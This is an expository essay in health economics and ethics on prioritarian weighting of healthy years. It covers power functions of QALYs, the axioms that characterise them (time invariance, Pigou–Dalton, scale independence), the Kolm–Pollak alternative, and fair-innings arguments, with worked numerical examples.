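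Unlike discounting, a power function applied to a person's total healthy years gives the same result whenever in life an illness occurs. Suppose a man will live to 80 and will spend one of those years with an illness that has a health weight of 0.5. His total is 79.5 healthy years whether he falls ill at 10 or at 70, so its square root is also the same. Someone who discounted his years at 3% would count the illness at 10 as about six times as bad as the illness at 70. The power function also never favours a shorter healthy life over a longer one for the same person. It affects the ranking only when a choice trades one person's years against another's, or when the outcome is uncertain.

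The philosopher Greg Bognar illustrates the same point with a thought experiment. A doctor has one dose of a drug and two patients, aged 20 and 70, each of whom would live for ten more years in good health with it. Because both gains would start today, a discount rate that counts from the present treats them alike, however high it is. The square root gives more weight to the younger patient's gain, because extending a life from 20 to 30 years adds 1.01 and extending one from 70 to 80 adds 0.58.

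A discount rate that counts from birth would also favour the younger patient, since her ten years come earlier in her life. *Fair innings?* (Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, 2021) separates this effect from priority by setting the discount rate on each period of a person's life to zero in a simulation with American survival and income data. The prioritarian formulas still favoured the young, and by more than the utilitarian formula, which favours them only because they usually have more years left to gain. The simulation used the logarithm and a function with an exponent of −1, both more strongly curved than any power with an exponent between 0 and 1. But the paper also proves that any strictly concave function adds priority for the young when two people have the same income and the same risks at each age.

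The title of their paper refers to the idea that everyone is entitled to a reasonable span of life, or "fair innings". The philosopher John Harris described a version with a threshold, after which a person has received their entitlement and any further years are a bonus. A power function has no such threshold. If the threshold were 70, somebody who would die at 69 would still have a claim to reach it, but somebody who would die at 71 would not have a claim to more time. With the square root, extra time for the first person counts only 1.4% more than extra time for the second.

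Impatience about a person's own future is also different from the *social discount rate*, which governments use to give less weight to later costs and benefits. Parfit (1983), in *Energy policy and the further future*, argued that distance in time is morally neutral. Later effects may be less certain, or may fall on people richer than we are, but Parfit thought these facts could not justify a uniform discount for time itself. An evaluator who uses the square root can agree, because an extra year has the same weight for a girl who would die at 10 next year as for a girl who would die at 10 a century from now.

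The closest parallel within a single life is attitude to risk. Imagine a woman who has an even chance of living to 20 or to 80, and who ranks gambles by the expected square root of her lifetime. The gamble is worth (√20 + √80)/2 = 6.71 to her, which is the square root of 45. She would therefore accept 45 years for certain in its place, although the gamble averages 50 years. Her risk aversion, as economists usually measure it, is (1 − γ)/t, the same expression as the discount rate above. *Uncertain Lifetime and Intertemporal Choice* (Bommier 2006) shows that such attitudes can lead people to discount their own future. Standard models of saving and spending assume that people are neutral about risks to the length of their lives. Without that assumption, constant aversion to such risks leads to an approximately constant discount rate, and aversion that declines with length of life leads to a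 declining rate.

By the same arithmetic, an evaluator would judge two lives of 45 years to be as good as one of 20 and one of 80. But the woman who gambles may get the 80 years herself, while a person who dies at 20 gets nothing from somebody else's long life. The evaluator's reason for preferring more equal lives also does not depend on anyone's attitude to risk. Even if two people were both neutral about gambles with their own years, a prioritarian would still give more weight to the years of whoever would die younger.

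## The axioms that concave weighting violates

Hansen and colleagues (2024) note that most economic evaluations of health care add up QALYs without transforming them. Anyone who does this assumes that, among people in the same health, a year counts the same whoever gets it. Hougaard and colleagues isolated this assumption by listing the axioms that both weighted and unweighted sums satisfy, then finding the one that only unweighted sums satisfy.

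### What weighted and unweighted sums share

In the model, a population has at least three people, and each person i is a pair (aᵢ, tᵢ), a health state and the time spent in it. We write a∗ for full health. The health states start without numerical values, so any health weights have to follow from the axioms. A planner ranks all possible distributions. We write h ≽ h′ if h is at least as good as h′, h ≻ h′ if it is better, and h ∼ h′ if the two are equally good. In the table, [x, y] is the distribution in which one person or group has x and everyone else has y.

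| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | It makes no difference who has which pair. | h ∼ hπ for every reordering π of the people |
| Separability | People unaffected by a choice do not influence how its options are ranked. | [x, y] ≽ [x′, y] if and only if [x, y′] ≽ [x′, y′] |
| Continuity | Very small changes in lifetimes do not cause jumps in the ranking. | If h¹, h², … approach h, with health states fixed, and each is ≽ h′, then h ≽ h′; likewise with the order reversed |
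| Full-health superiority | Moving someone to full health for the same time never makes things worse. | [(a∗, t), y] ≽ [(a, t), y] |
| Monotonicity in time | More time in full health is better. | [(a∗, t), y] ≻ [(a∗, t′), y] if t > t′ |
| Zero condition | The health state of someone with no lifetime is irrelevant. | [(a, 0), y] ∼ [(a′, 0), y] |
| Positive lifetime desirability | Some time in any health state is at least as good as none. | [(a, t), y] ≽ [(a, 0), y] |

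In a 2012 version of their paper, Hougaard and colleagues made the last axiom stricter by requiring any time alive to be better than none. A health state with a weight of exactly 0 violates the strict version, and later papers use the weaker one. Both versions exclude states worse than death, which many health questionnaires allow for. Hansen and colleagues keep the restriction in their 2026 paper because a life worse than death is worse than even zero healthy years, so it has no healthy years equivalent.

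A power transformation satisfies all seven axioms. For example, in the power QALY sum, each person contributes q(a)t^γ. Reordering the people does not change the sum, and the terms for unaffected people cancel when we compare two options. The function t^γ is continuous, rises with t and equals 0 when t is 0. The health weights run from 0 to 1, with 1 for full health, so neither better health nor more time can lower the score. Moreno-Ternero, Platz and Østerdal (2022), in *QALYs, DALYs, and HALYs*, also note that power functions in general still add up a separate amount for each person, so they keep separability and the other basic axioms.

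In fact, the seven axioms leave the transformation almost entirely open. Suppose a man will live for 40 years with chronic pain, and we replace his life with one of t∗ years in full health. If t∗ is 0, the new distribution is no better than the old one, and if t∗ is 40, it is no worse. By continuity, the two must be equally good at some value in between, and by monotonicity there is only one such value. This is his healthy years equivalent, f(a, t). Separability ensures that it does not depend on anybody else's life, and anonymity that the same f applies to everyone. Hougaard and colleagues then use a theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu to show that a ranking satisfies the basic axioms exactly when we can score each distribution by

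g(f(a₁, t₁)) + … + g(f(aₙ, tₙ)),

where g is continuous and strictly increasing. It can be a straight line, a square root or a square. Somebody who adds up years and somebody who adds up their square roots therefore have no disagreement about any axiom in the table.

### Time invariance and the straight line

They disagree about *time invariance*, the axiom that it does not matter which of two people in the same health gets extra years. Suppose one person has s years in health state a and another has t years in the same state. Under *time invariance at common health*,

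[(a, s + c), (a, t), y] ∼ [(a, s), (a, t + c), y]

for any number of extra years c. *Time invariance at full health* is the same condition restricted to a = a∗. Hougaard and colleagues prove two theorems about these conditions:

- A ranking satisfies the basic axioms and time invariance at common health exactly when it ranks distributions by unweighted QALYs, the sum of q(a)t.
- A ranking satisfies the basic axioms and time invariance at full health exactly when it ranks distributions by unweighted HYEs, the sum of f(a, t).

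To see why the QALY formula has to be linear in time, let φ(t) be the amount that t years in some health state add to the score. We can set φ(0) = 0, since subtracting the same constant from everyone's contribution leaves the ranking unchanged. Now suppose one person has s years in this state, another has none, and we have t years to give away. If the first person gets them, the two contribute φ(s + t) + φ(0). If the second gets them, they contribute φ(s) + φ(t). Time invariance makes these equal, so

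φ(s + t) = φ(s) + φ(t).

This is Cauchy's functional equation, whose only continuous solutions are straight lines through zero. Setting s = t gives φ(2t) = 2φ(t), adding t again gives φ(3t) = 3φ(t), and so on. It follows that any fraction of a year adds that fraction of a full year's value. Continuity extends this to all other lengths of time, so φ(t) = kt, where k depends only on the health state. Dividing each k by the k for full health gives the weights q(a).

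If time invariance holds only at full health, the same argument applies to g alone, because t years in full health are their own healthy years equivalent. The function g then has to be linear, but f can still be nonlinear. Suppose a planner uses the figures of the woman who thinks 40 years with chronic pain are as good as 25 healthy years, but 10 years with it are only as good as 4. One life of 40 years with the pain then adds 25 to the HYE sum, while four lives of 10 years with it add 16. Under time invariance at common health, the one long life and the four short ones would have to be equally good. A planner can therefore reject proportional health weights and still add up healthy years without giving anyone priority.

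Even the restricted version of time invariance contradicts the Pigou–Dalton principle. Suppose two healthy people will live to 10 and 35, and we can give one of them 25 more years. If the shorter-lived person gets them, both live to 35. If the other person does, the lifetimes are 10 and 60. Under time invariance, these outcomes are equally good. But moving 25 years from the longer life to the shorter one turns 10 and 60 into 35 and 35, which is an improvement under the Pigou–Dalton principle. No ranking can satisfy both axioms, so prioritarians about years have to give up time invariance whichever concave function they choose.

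### The size of the violation

The girl who will die at 10 and the man who will die at 60 are both in full health, so under time invariance we should be indifferent about who gets ten more years. The sum of square roots is 12.22 if she gets them and 11.53 if he does. If both had a condition with a health weight of 0.5, the power QALY sums would be half as large, 6.11 and 5.76, and giving the years to the girl would still produce the larger sum. The power QALY sum therefore violates the axiom at every health state whose weight is above zero.

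We can measure how serious the violation is by calculating how many years the man's treatment would have to add for the two options to tie. This is a better measure than the difference between the two sums, because each exponent produces scores on a different scale.

| Exponent γ | Sum if the girl gets ten years | Sum if the man gets ten years | Years the man would need for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
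| 1 | 80 | 80 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 37.44 | 36.24 | 13.5 |
| 0.5 | 12.22 | 11.53 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 4.09 | 3.92 | 38 |

Any exponent below 1 violates time invariance, but an evaluator who chooses 0.8 departs from it much less than one who chooses 0.2. Because the power sum satisfies anonymity, both are still indifferent between two people in the same health who would live equally long. Evaluators with different exponents disagree only about people whose lifetimes differ.

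### Is it unfair to the longer-lived?

Hougaard and colleagues describe time invariance as an "absence of lifetime discrimination", meaning that nobody is less worthy of treatment just because they have a longer life. It is natural to worry that the square root discriminates in this way, since in the case of the girl and the man, he loses only because he would live longer without treatment.

The philosopher John Harris has defended a broader principle, that everyone is equally entitled to continued life and that lives in poor health are as valuable as any others as long as the people living them value them. Moreno-Ternero and Østerdal (2015), in *The implications of equal value of life and prioritarianism*, turn this into an axiom by removing the requirement that the two people be in the same health. Under this axiom, it makes no difference which of them gets c extra years, whatever their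 health.

Together with the zero condition and monotonicity, that axiom forces the planner to rank distributions by total years alone, so a treatment that relieved pain without extending life would be worthless. To see why, we can start with any distribution and move everybody's years to Ann, which by the axiom doesn't change its value. The others now have no lifetime, so by the zero condition we can treat them as being in full health. We then move all the years from Ann to Ben, one of the others, and treat Ann as being in full health too. Now everyone is in full health and Ben has all the years. Each step was neutral, so the original distribution was exactly as good as this one, whatever illnesses it contained.

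Few people would accept this, and limiting the axiom to people in the same health avoids it. But then someone who adds up QALYs has to explain why a person's health may affect how much their extra years count but their lifetime may not. The obvious explanation is that ten years in pain are a smaller benefit than ten healthy years, whereas ten healthy years are the same benefit for the girl and the man. This is a good reply if only the size of a benefit matters, but prioritarians deny that, so the complaint about discrimination gives them no independent reason to change their minds.

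They answer that the man is no less worthy than the girl. He has a weaker claim because he already has more of what both people are asking for, and he would have the stronger claim if he were the one who would die at 10. On this view, an evaluator should replace time invariance with an axiom that favours the shorter-lived person, as Moreno-Ternero and Østerdal do.

This answer is convincing when the difference in lifetimes is large, but less so when it is small. Suppose two women would die at 60 and 62, and we can give one of them ten more years. Many people would toss a coin. An evaluator who uses the square root must choose the first woman, because any strictly concave function breaks such ties in favour of the shorter life. This preference is very weak, since the square root would favour the second woman if her treatment added about two months more than the first woman's. Unweighted addition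 is just as sensitive to small differences in gains, since a single extra day for either woman would settle the choice.

The plausibility of time invariance also depends on what t measures. Hougaard and colleagues remark that some of their axioms are less controversial if everyone in the population is the same age. If t is the time people have left, time invariance implies that giving ten more years to a healthy woman of 20 is as good as giving them to a healthy man of 80, although he has already lived four times as long. People who are all 20 have lived equally long, but a prioritarian would still object because someone who will die at 30 will have a shorter life than someone who will die at 80. Hougaard and colleagues call the appeal of time invariance controversial, and they think this casts doubt on the unweighted measures that rely on it.

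### When the average is not enough

Time invariance has the practical advantage of requiring less data. In a healthy population of fixed size, an evaluator who adds up years needs to know only the average lifetime, whereas one who uses a power function needs the whole distribution of lifetimes.

Suppose 95 people out of 100 will live to 80 and the other five will die at 10. A health service can add one year to each of the 95 long lives or 19 years to each of the five short ones. Either programme adds 95 years in total. The last column gives the lifetime that would produce the same sum of square roots if everyone had it.

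| Programme | Lifetimes | Average | Equally good lifetime for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 people at 10, 95 at 80 | 76.5 | 74.9 |
| One year for each long-lived person | 5 people at 10, 95 at 81 | 77.5 | 75.8 |
| 19 years for each short-lived person | 5 people at 29, 95 at 80 | 77.5 | 76.8 |

The two programmes have the same effect on the average lifetime, but the second adds about twice as much to the sum of square roots. An official who took the square root of the average would miss this difference.

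For length of life alone, the extra information is usually easy to get, because national statistics include the number of deaths at each age. It is harder to get for health. We can calculate unweighted QALYs from the total time that the population spends in each health state, which we can estimate by asking samples of people about their health at different times. For a power QALY sum, we also need to know how long each person spends in each state, because 40 years of pain for one person no longer count the same as ten years each for four people.

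A power function also breaks the equivalence between QALYs and *disability-adjusted life years* (DALYs), which measure how far people fall short of a long life in full health. Moreno-Ternero and colleagues write a person's contribution to the DALY score as q(a)t − r, where r is a reference lifetime. If r is fixed, subtracting it changes every total by the same amount, so QALYs and DALYs rank all distributions the same way. The rankings agree only because both measures are linear in time. With a power, we must choose whether to apply it to the years people live or to the years they lose. Moreno-Ternero and colleagues mention both options and leave the choice to later research.

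Transforming shortfalls instead of years lived can reverse the priority. With a reference lifetime of 90, treating the girl leaves her 70 years short and the man 30, while treating the man leaves her 80 years short and him 20. The square roots of these shortfalls add up to 13.84 if we treat the girl and 13.42 if we treat the man, so the smaller loss now comes from treating the man. An evaluator who transforms shortfalls needs an exponent above 1 to give priority to the shorter-lived person. With squares, the loss is 5,800 if we treat the girl and 6,800 if we treat the man.

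## The axioms that lead to a power function

Under time invariance, when the same extra years could go to either of two healthy people, giving them to the shorter-lived person is at least as good as giving them to the longer-lived one, and vice versa. Prioritarians can keep the first claim but have to reject the reverse.

Suppose everyone is in full health, so that a distribution is simply a list of lifetimes. The basic axioms then let us score it by g(t₁) + … + g(tₙ), where g is continuous and increasing but otherwise unrestricted. Under *one-sided time invariance*, extra years are at least as good when they go to the shorter-lived person. If one person would live s years and another t years, with s < t, then

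(s + c, t) ≽ (s, t + c)

for any number of extra years c. In terms of g,

g(s + c) − g(s) ≥ g(t + c) − g(t).

Setting t = s + c and rearranging gives

2g(s + c) ≥ g(s) + g(s + 2c).

The value of g halfway between two lifetimes is therefore at least the average of its values at those lifetimes. A continuous function with this property is concave. Conversely, every concave function satisfies the axiom, because each further step of the same size raises it by no more than the step before.

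Concave functions in this sense include straight lines, so the axiom rules out priority for the longer-lived but doesn't require priority for the shorter-lived. Somebody who adds up years satisfies it. A planner with a "fair innings" rule, who counts each year up to 70 in full and each later year as half, also satisfies it. This planner would rather give ten years to a woman who would die at 60 than to one who would die at 75, but is indifferent between giving them to a girl who would die at 10 and to a woman who would die at 50.

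### Pigou–Dalton and strict concavity

The Pigou–Dalton principle does require it. As in the derivation for welfare, it makes g strictly concave. Hansen and colleagues prove the result for years as Theorem 1 of their 2026 paper: a ranking satisfies the basic axioms and Pigou–Dalton exactly when we can represent it by adding up a strictly concave function of each person's healthy years. (Their model also includes people's productivity, which we can hold at its maximum here.)

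The Pigou–Dalton principle is the strict form of one-sided time invariance, with "better" in place of "at least as good". This is because giving extra years to the shorter-lived person has the same result as giving them to the longer-lived person and then transferring them. If the extra years would take the shorter-lived person past the other, anonymity lets us swap the two people and treat the change as a smaller transfer. The weak form is compatible with full time invariance, but the strict form contradicts it.

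### Scale independence

Infinitely many functions are strictly concave. The axiom that reduces them to powers is *time scale independence at full health*: if everyone is in full health, multiplying all lifetimes by the same positive number c leaves the ranking unchanged. In symbols,

(t₁, …, tₙ) ≽ (t₁′, …, tₙ′) if and only if (ct₁, …, ctₙ) ≽ (ct₁′, …, ctₙ′).

A stronger version, which covers people in any state of health, also determines how health enters the formula.

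Given the basic axioms, scale independence follows from time invariance. A planner who accepts time invariance adds up healthy years, and multiplying every lifetime by c multiplies every total by c. The converse is false. If a planner adds up square roots, doubling every lifetime multiplies every sum by √2, so the ranking stays the same even though the planner violates time invariance. For any exponent,

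(ct₁)^γ + … + (ctₙ)^γ = c^γ(t₁^γ + … + tₙ^γ).

The table compares five functions, all of which satisfy the basic axioms.

| g(t) | Time invariance | One-sided time invariance | Pigou–Dalton | Scale independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| √t | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| t² | No | No | No | Yes |
| t up to 70, then half of each later year | No | Yes | No | No |
| 1 − e^(−0.02t) | No | Yes | Yes | No |

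Somebody who adds up years therefore accepts scale independence, one of the two axioms behind the power function, and has to reject the other. They accept scale independence because it follows from time invariance, which prioritarians reject. The last function in the table gives priority to shorter lives without satisfying scale independence, so prioritarians who want a power function need a separate argument for that axiom.

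### From scale independence to powers

Theorem 2 of Hansen and colleagues adds scale independence at full health to the axioms of Theorem 1. A ranking satisfies all these axioms exactly when it can be represented by the sum of f^γ across people, where f is a person's healthy years equivalent and γ is between 0 and 1. The proof only has to cover people in full health, because the planner treats anyone else as if they had f years in full health.

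We have already seen that powers satisfy scale independence. To show that little else does, we can ask at what rate a planner would trade one person's time for another's. Assume that g is smooth. For very small changes, time for somebody who would live s years counts g′(s)/g′(t) times as much as time for somebody who would live t years. If we multiply all the lifetimes by c, the small changes grow by the same factor, and the planner must still accept the same trades. So

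g′(cs)/g′(ct) = g′(s)/g′(t).

Setting t = 1 and writing h(s) for g′(s)/g′(1), we get

h(cs) = h(c)h(s).

This is a multiplicative version of Cauchy's equation, and its continuous positive solutions are power functions. For example, suppose time for somebody who would die at 20 counts twice as much as time for somebody who would die at 80. If we divide both lifetimes by four, the ratio must stay the same, so time for somebody who would die at 5 counts twice as much as at 20, and four times as much as at 80. The weight doubles each time we divide the lifetime by four, as 1/√t does.

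The slope of g is therefore proportional to t^(γ−1) for some number γ, and integrating it gives three kinds of function:

- t^γ, if γ is positive
- log t, if γ is zero
- −t^γ, if γ is negative, as in −1/t.

Hougaard and colleagues trace this approach to a 1936 article on consumer spending by the economist Abram Bergson, who then published under the name Burk. Atkinson used the same family of functions for incomes in a 1970 article, and the health economist Adam Wagstaff discussed the approach for QALYs in 1991.

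The model allows a lifetime of zero, which excludes the logarithm and the negative powers. A lifetime of zero has to be worse than any positive one, so g(0) would have to be lower than log t for every positive t. No number is that low, because log t falls without limit as t approaches zero, as does −1/t. That leaves the positive powers, which equal 0 at t = 0. Pigou–Dalton then excludes γ = 1, which gives a straight line, and higher exponents, which give curves that bend upward. Hougaard and colleagues' earlier theorem does not assume Pigou–Dalton, so it permits any positive exponent.

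Economists have long used scale independence in measuring income inequality, where they often want an index that stays the same if all incomes rise by the same percentage. Hougaard, Moreno-Ternero and Østerdal (2013), in *On the measurement of the (multidimensional) inequality of health distributions*, construct such an index for health. They find the lifetime that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it, divide it by the average lifetime, and subtract the result from 1. If a planner sums the square roots of lifetimes, lifetimes of 10 and 70 years are as good as two of 33.2. The average is 40, so the index is 0.17, which means the planner would give up 17% of all the years to have the rest shared equally. Doubling the lifetimes to 20 and 140 leaves the index at 0.17.

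A higher γ gives less weight to transfers at the bottom of the distribution, not more, as the paper describes it. At γ = 0.8, the index for 10 and 70 falls to about 0.07.

### Adler's version for welfare

Adler applies a similar idea to welfare. He starts from the principle that if two measures of well-being contain exactly the same information, the choice between them is arbitrary and should not affect the ranking of outcomes.

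The result depends on which welfare comparisons we can make. Suppose we could compare gains within Ann's life and within Bob's, but never Ann's with Bob's. We could then rescale Ann's numbers without changing Bob's, and Adler notes that no rule would give a stable ranking unless it always followed one person's interests. If we can instead say how many times better off Ann is than Bob, the only change that preserves all the information is to multiply everybody's numbers by the same constant. This is *ratio rescaling*, and a ranking that is unaffected by it satisfies scale independence for welfare. When welfare levels are positive, the argument about slopes applies again, with w in place of t, and leads to the Atkinson family. The family here includes the logarithm and the negative powers, which would be ruled out if any life had zero welfare.

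### Smaller units and longer lives

Hougaard and colleagues also defend scale independence for years by arguing that an evaluation should not depend on whether we count in days, months or years. This is uncontroversial, but it is not enough to justify the axiom. All the numbers become twelve times larger if we count the same lives in months instead of years, and also if everyone lives twelve times as long. Scale independence requires the ranking to stay the same in both cases, but the argument about units covers only the first.

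The economist Amartya Sen pointed out this ambiguity for welfare in 1977. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, illustrate it with a rule that has a minimum acceptable level. They suggest reading the numbers as life expectancies, so the minimum could be 25 years. If everyone reaches it in both options, the planner chooses the option with the larger total. Otherwise, the planner chooses the option whose worst-off person lives longer.

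Given a choice between lifetimes of 40 and 70 years and lifetimes of 50 and 50, the planner chooses the first, because 110 is more than 100. Now suppose every life were half as long, so that the options are 20 and 35 or 25 and 25. The planner chooses the second, because someone would die before 25 in the first. If we count these shorter lives in half-years, the options are again 40 and 70 or 50 and 50, but the minimum becomes 50 half-years, so the planner still chooses the second. The planner's choice therefore changed because people would die younger, not because of the unit.

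That rule violates continuity and Pigou–Dalton, but the other axioms do not rule out every alternative to a power function. The function 1 − e^(−0.02t) satisfies all of them, and a planner who counts in months, m, can use 1 − e^(−0.02m/12) and get exactly the same ranking. We can rewrite any function for a new unit in this way, so the argument from units excludes none of them. In Morreau and Weymark's framework, a planner may choose any ranking that satisfies the other axioms for one unit of measurement. Unit invariance then determines only how to express that ranking in other units.

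Treating the two cases alike is somewhat excusable for welfare, because welfare has no natural unit in which to state a minimum. But Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, thinks that a ranking can treat some level of welfare as special without relying on any particular scale, much as a rock collector can insist on rocks above a certain hardness. Nebel still grants that a theory that satisfies such invariance conditions is preferable, other things being equal. The excuse doesn't apply to lifetimes, since 25 years is the same length of time whatever unit we use.

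Defending scale independence therefore requires a moral premise, that our priorities should stay the same if every life became longer in the same proportion. Hansen and colleagues state one when they write that "only relative lifetime is normatively relevant". If people usually lived to 600 instead of 60, and everything in life slowed down to match, so that childhood lasted 180 years, dying at 100 might be as bad, compared with dying at 600, as dying at 10 is compared with dying at 60. But if people lived to 600 and still developed at the same pace as now, somebody who died at 100 would have grown up, worked and perhaps had grandchildren. Many of us would then give her less priority over the person who lives to 600 than we now give the child over the person who lives to 60. The premise is most convincing in the first case, where lengthening everyone's life is most like changing the unit of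 time.

### The Kolm–Pollak function

A planner could instead hold that priorities should stay the same if everyone gained the same *number* of years. Hougaard and colleagues show in their 2013 paper that the basic axioms, Pigou–Dalton and this condition at full health lead to a sum of

−e^(−βt),

where β is positive. Economists name the form after Serge-Christophe Kolm, who introduced it for measuring inequality in 1969, and Robert Pollak, who derived it for consumer spending in 1971. Adding 1 to each person's term gives the exponential function in the earlier table, so the two rank distributions identically.

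The derivation is like the one for powers. Adding c years to every lifetime must leave the planner's trades unchanged, so

g′(s + c)/g′(t + c) = g′(s)/g′(t).

The slope of g therefore changes by the same percentage with each extra year. Pigou–Dalton requires the slope to fall, because a rising slope would give priority to longer lives and a constant slope would give no priority. With β = 0.02, the weight of extra time falls by about 2% for each year of life. A planner would get the same ranking by discounting everyone's years at a constant rate of 2%, counted from birth.

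Suppose a planner must choose whether to give two people lifetimes of 10 and 70 years or 35 years each. The last two columns of the table give the lifetime that would be as good as the unequal option if both people had it.

| | Unequal option | Equal option | Equivalent under √t | Equivalent under −e^(−0.02t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original lifetimes | 10 and 70 | 35 and 35 | 33.2 | 31.5 |
| Every life half as long | 5 and 35 | 17.5 and 17.5 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
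| Every life 20 years longer | 30 and 90 | 55 and 55 | 56.0 | 51.5 |

Both planners start by choosing the equal option. If every life is half as long, the planner who uses the exponential switches to the unequal option, because the gap between the two people has shrunk from 60 years to 30. The planner who uses the square root does not switch, because one person still lives seven times as long as the other. If everyone instead gains 20 years, only the planner who uses the square root switches, because the longer life is now three times the shorter one.

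The second switch seems reasonable. Somebody who dies at 30, unlike somebody who dies at 10, has had a chance to grow up, so it makes sense to worry less about the gap. But the exponential avoids the extremely high weights that the square root gives to time just after birth. With β = 0.02, a very small gain at birth counts only 3.3 times as much as the same gain at 60.

But the exponential has an upper bound, which causes problems with long lives. With the same β, 23 more years for a girl who would die at 10 count for more than any number of extra years for a man who would die at 60. Under the square root, 47 more years for him would outweigh her gain.

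A planner may also reject both premises. If t is the number of years since birth, a planner who counts lifetimes from conception will use √(t + 0.75). This function is strictly concave, but its ranking can change if all lifetimes double or if everyone gains the same number of years.

### Zero lifetimes and the logarithm

The upper limit on the exponent comes from a moral principle, Pigou–Dalton, while the lower limit comes from a decision to include lifetimes of zero. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that a model with only positive lifetimes could use the logarithm or a negative power. Such a model would also fit the survey evidence better, since many estimates of the exponent are below zero.

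Moreno-Ternero and Østerdal (2014), in *Normative foundations for equity-sensitive population health evaluation functions*, require every lifetime to be strictly positive. They point out that nobody can test the zero condition, because it is unclear what it means for someone with no lifetime to be healthy or ill. They replace both this condition and the axiom that some time alive is at least as good as none with the assumption that good health hardly matters if it is brief enough. Specifically, they assume that any distribution would become worse if any one person's life were replaced by a sufficiently short one in full health.

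They then consider an axiom about *relative lifetime comparisons*: multiplying one person's lifetime by some factor is just as good as multiplying anybody else's by the same factor. Lengthening a life from 10 years to 20 is then as good as lengthening one from 40 to 80. For healthy people, this means that

g(cs) − g(s) = g(ct) − g(t).

For a given c, multiplying any lifetime by c must add the same amount to the score, and the only continuous increasing functions with this property are logarithms, up to a change of scale. The axiom is time invariance with multiplication in place of addition. It leads to a strictly concave function even though it contains no condition about equality, so there is no need to assume Pigou–Dalton as well.

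A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the planner can multiply everyone's lifetimes together. The planner multiplies QALYs if the axiom covers all health states, and healthy years equivalents if it covers only full health. These *multiplicative* models need strictly positive lifetimes. If one person's lifetime were zero, the product would be zero, and giving the others more years would no longer be an improvement.

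The size of the population does not affect how the planner trades one person's years against another's under a product, because the logarithm of the product is a sum with a separate term for each person. Very short lives are a more serious problem than the worry Moreno-Ternero and Østerdal mention, that a product may be too sensitive to inequality in a large population. Under the logarithm, one more day for a baby who would otherwise live for one day is as good as 40 more years for a woman who would die at 40. Under −1/t, it is as good as 40 more years for each of 14,600 such women. Under the square root, it is less than 1% as good as 40 more years for one of them.

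These comparisons are a better reason to keep the exponent above zero than the technical point about g(0), but they are not decisive. A planner choosing only between treatments for older children and adults may never face such a case, and could use −1/t for those choices without committing to it for newborns.

### Negative welfare and states worse than death

The square root is undefined for negative welfare, and joining two powers at zero can't give a function that is strictly concave on each side and always preserves rankings when everyone's welfare is rescaled. Suppose we use w^γ for positive welfare and −|w|^δ for negative welfare. Multiplying everyone's welfare by c then multiplies the positive terms by c^γ and the negative terms by c^δ. Since some distributions include people on both sides of zero, rankings are sure to stay the same only if γ = δ. But strict concavity requires γ < 1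 above zero and δ > 1 below zero, so the exponents can't be equal.

This helps explain why scale independence excludes otherwise reasonable priority views once welfare can be negative. Nebel credits this result to the philosopher Campbell Brown. A planner could still count welfare above zero as w and welfare below zero as 2w. This function is scale independent and gives extra weight to gains for people below zero, but it gives no priority to the worse off of two people who are both above zero or both below it.

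States worse than death cause a similar problem for health. Hansen and colleagues exclude them, but note that one could extend the power QALY formula, q(a)t^γ, to negative health weights, with a different justification. The extended formula would also give priority to the wrong person. Suppose two patients will spend 4 and 16 years in a state with a weight of −0.5. With γ = 0.5, their scores add up to −0.5 × (2 + 4) = −3. If each spent ten years in that state, the total would be −3.16. The planner would therefore prefer the unequal split, because each further year of suffering counts for less.

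The Kolm–Pollak function avoids this problem when the planner applies it to welfare, because −e^(−βw) is increasing and strictly concave at every level, positive or negative. Its ranking does not change when we move the zero of the scale, but it does depend on the unit, since the same β gives stronger priority when we measure welfare in smaller units. The ranking from a power function depends on the zero but not on the unit. A planner who works with welfare therefore needs a non-arbitrary zero to use a power function, or a non-arbitrary unit to use the Kolm–Pollak function.

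## Whole lifetimes, remaining years or years gained

The axioms behind the power function apply to any measure of time that starts at zero, so a planner who accepts them all must still decide what t counts. Hansen and colleagues mention that t could plausibly be a person's total lifetime or the extra lifetime from some starting point until death or retirement. If the starting point is today, t is the number of years the person has left. If it is the date on which the person would die without treatment, t is the number of years the treatment adds.

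Suppose A is 20 and has ten years left, while B is 70 and has five. Both will stay in full health until they die, and a planner can give one of them a little more time. The table shows how a planner with γ = 0.5 would compare them.

| What t counts | t for A | t for B | Weight of a little more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole lifetime | 30 | 75 | 1.58 times as much for A |
| Remaining years | 10 | 5 | 1.41 times as much for B |
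| Years gained | 0 | 0 | The same for both |

These are ratios of slopes. For one full extra year, the first two are slightly lower, at 1.57 and 1.38.

Changing the exponent does not remove the reversal. The ratio is 2.5^(1 − γ) in favour of A on the first reading and 2^(1 − γ) in favour of B on the second. Both ratios grow as the planner gives more priority to the worse off, from 1.20 and 1.15 at γ = 0.8 to 2.08 and 1.74 at γ = 0.2, so the choice of what t counts matters more.

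The third reading gives no priority to either person, because a year gained adds √1 whoever gets it. The curve affects only how widely we spread the gains. Four people who gain one year each score 4, while one person who gains ten years scores 3.16, so the planner would give up six years of life in total to benefit more people. The scores are the same whether the recipients would otherwise die at 10 or at 90, so this is not priority for the worse off, though some people may find it attractive. The result also depends on whether we evaluate gains together or separately. A treatment that adds 16 years to someone's life scores 4, but two treatments that add eight years each to the same life score 5.66 in total if we evaluate them separately. This leaves prioritarians to choose between whole lifetimes and remaining years.

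### Fair innings and whole lives

The best-known argument for helping A is that B has already had a fair innings, often put at seventy years. In *Intergenerational Equity* (1997), the health economist Alan Williams noted that this argument concerns what happens over a person's whole life rather than their condition at any one moment.

Williams treated age at death as only a first approximation, because the quality of a life matters as well as its length. He also thought that the argument required more discrimination against the elderly than efficiency alone would. *One and done?* quotes his call for "self-restraint by us elderly", especially those who had enjoyed good health all their lives.

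The remaining-years reading oddly gives two people different priority even when they will live equally long. Suppose a woman of 20 and a man of 70 will both die at 80. She has sixty years left and he has ten, so under the square root, extra time counts 2.45 times as much for him as for her. In fifty years she will have ten years left and the priority he has today. Kappel (1997), in *Equality, Priority, and Time*, notes that views of this kind may be hard to turn into policy because their aims keep changing as time passes. If t is the whole lifetime, the two have equal claims at every point.

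Adler's approach also uses whole lives. One reason is that the same person lives through all the years. A good decade can make up for an earlier bad one in a woman's life only if she is the one who lives it. Looking only at her future leaves out part of what determines how well her life goes.

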